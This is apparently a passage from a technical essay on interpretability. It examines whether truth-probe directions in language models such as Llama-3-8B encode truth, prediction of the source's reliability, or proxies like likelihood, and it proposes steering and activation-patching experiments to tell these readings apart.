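Llama-3-8B behaves as this account predicts. The correct ending of a new sentence was about 4.5 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones (a log-probability difference of 1.52). Adding the truth direction to all activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability again. Because this changed the activations at every token, it doesn't show that function words carried the signal.

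To see what an anticipatory score at "in" would measure, suppose that 80% of texts are reliable and the rest are unreliable. In the reliable texts, 95% of statements are true, and in the unreliable ones, 50% are.

| Earlier statements | Chance that the next statement is true |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| Three true | 0.93 |
| One false | 0.63 |
| Three false | 0.50 |

At the start of a text, the score at "in" should lean toward "true" for nearly every city. The score would be a prediction based on the source, and it would be wrong when "Estonia" follows.

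A lower score after false statements could be a forecast that the next statement will be false too, or a leftover judgement of the previous claim. To tell these apart, a researcher could insert a sentence saying that the next statement comes from an encyclopedia. The score should then recover if it is a forecast, but stay low if it is a leftover judgement.

### Steering the word before the ending

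Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether a truth direction has an effect at this position. They changed the activation of the last token before the claim is complete:

h_new = h + κ·α·θ

Here θ is the probe's direction, α is the size of the shift, and κ is +1 or −1. They then measured the change in log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending with the same number of tokens. The random ending serves as a control because a large shift can change the probability of almost any word. Reversing the sign of κ checks that the effect depends on the direction of the shift and doesn't come only from disrupting the model.

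The numbers below are invented, for "The city of Riga is in".

| Ending | Change after adding | Change after subtracting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ("Latvia") | +0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Random | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The result is the difference between the two differences, 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. Adding the direction instead of subtracting it multiplies the probability of the correct ending, relative to the random one, by e^0.9, or about 2.5. If the shift had raised the probability of both endings by the same factor, the result would be zero. To compare models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided the result by the residual standard deviation and took the absolute value. With a standard deviation of 2, the example gives 0.45.

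At the largest shift, the effect pooled over 16 models and three datasets was 0.439 for the multiple-instance probe's "true" direction, 0.411 for the truth-and-polarity probe and 0.155 for the mean-difference probe. These values aren't on the same scale as Marks and Tegmark's effects, where 1 means a complete change from false to true.

Dropping the sign inflates the average for weak directions, because chance results above and below zero no longer cancel. With 700 statements per cell and independent errors, even a useless direction would average about 0.06. This hardly affects the two larger values, but it makes 0.155 less impressive.

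The low value also seems to conflict with Marks and Tegmark's experiment, in which mean-difference directions usually steered best. The position of the shift could explain this. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations at the end of the claim, where they had trained the probe, and asked the model whether the claim was true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations before the claim was complete and measured the probability the model assigned to its ending.

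In the example statements from all three datasets, the steered token is a function word: "in" for cities, "of" for drugs and "a" for word definitions. According to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, this part of the statement can't carry a truth signal, yet changing it along a truth direction changes the ending. These findings are compatible, because the experiment writes a value into "in" that the model may never put there itself. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the direction at "in", but it doesn't show that an unaltered "in" contains a judgement.

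Anticipation would explain the response to steering. To test this, a researcher could run the model after two false statements and replace only the component along θ at "in" with its value from a run after two true ones. If the correct ending regains much of the 1.52 it lost because of the false statements, the model normally uses this component at "in" to predict the ending. If it regains almost nothing, the response to steering is weak evidence about normal processing.

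### Why a direction can steer without tracking truth

The truth-and-polarity probe steers nearly as well as the multiple-instance probe but classifies and generalises much worse. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that it captures a causally relevant but noisy signal. Another explanation is that the two tests measure different things. Classification depends on the offset and cutoffs as well as the direction, and the probe loses marks for labelling statements about invented places true or false. Steering uses only the direction, so a probe with a good direction and badly placed cutoffs would steer well and classify badly.

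Successful steering doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text steered LLaMA-2-13B with effects of 0.70 and 0.54, although probes trained on that text classify truth poorly. This may be because true translations are also likely ones, so the model could be responding to likelihood and still give the same answers as if it were responding to truth.

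At "in", a direction that only makes the model more confident would also pass the test. Suppose the log-probability of "Latvia" is 8 higher than that of a random ending. If adding the direction widens this gap to 9.6 and subtracting it narrows the gap to 6.4, the difference-in-differences is 3.2, even though the direction changes only confidence. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model links truth to confidence in this way, so the two may be hard to separate in real models.

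A direction that favours country names in general would also pass if the random ending isn't a country, so a wrong country such as "Estonia" would be a stricter comparison. Negated prompts would help distinguish truth from both confidence and likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", a truth direction should lower the likely but wrong "France" relative to other countries, while a likelihood or confidence direction should raise it.

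### A test that separates the three readings

A truth probe's score on a punctuation mark may come from a proxy for truth, a stored summary of the claim, or the model's prediction of later text. Telling these apart requires activation patching as well as probe scores. The test texts pair each city with a correct and an incorrect country and end the claim with either a period or a question mark. Each text then continues with either a request for a verdict on the claim or the start of another claim.

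The researcher first keeps the mark fixed and changes the claim, then keeps the claim fixed and changes the mark. In each case, the researcher compares the scores at the mark and copies the mark's activation from one version into the other. Copying only the part that the probe uses requires a small formula. To copy from a true version into a false one:

h_new = h_false + [(w·h_true − w·h_false) / (w·w)]·w

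The mark then has the same score as in the true version, and everything orthogonal to w is unchanged. The three readings predict different results.

| Measurement | Proxy | Summary | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when only the claim becomes false | about the same | falls | falls if the source now seems less reliable |
| Score when only the mark changes | can change a lot | about the same | about the same, unless the mark suggests a different source |
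| Verdict on the claim after copying along w from the other claim | unchanged | moves toward the other claim's verdict | unchanged |
| Ending of the next claim after the same copying | unchanged | unchanged | correct ending becomes more or less likely |

Some of the claims should contain "not", because a proxy such as likelihood could otherwise change the verdict too.

Copying the whole activation, and separately only the part along w, shows whether the probe's direction captures the information stored at the punctuation mark. Suppose D, the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", is −2 for the false version and +3 for the true one.

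| Copied into the false version, at the period | D | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.0 | 0% |
| The whole activation | +0.5 | 50% |
| Only the part along w, if the probe has found the stored information | +0.3 | 46% |
| Only the part along w, if it hasn't | −1.9 | 2% |

In the last row, half of the effect still comes from the period's activation, but along other directions. Those directions could encode the names of the city and the country, which the model then uses at a later token to compute whether the claim is true. Asking the model which country the text named, instead of whether the claim is true, would show whether the copied activation contains the names.

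Swapping the period's whole activation may have little effect even if the period stores information, because the model can still use the word "Estonia" at later tokens. The researcher should therefore also swap everything in the claim except the period, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas. If the verdict still partly matches the old claim, the period must have preserved something about it.

The same procedure could settle the opening case, in which the probe scores the question mark as "true" after a false claim. If copying the component along w from a true version of the claim changes the model's verdict, the question mark holds a usable judgement and the probe's boundary is in the wrong place for that token. If only copying the whole activation changes the verdict, the probe is using the wrong direction there. If neither does, and the reverse swap also shows nothing preserved at the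 question mark, the score of 0.95 is unrelated to the model's judgement of the claim.
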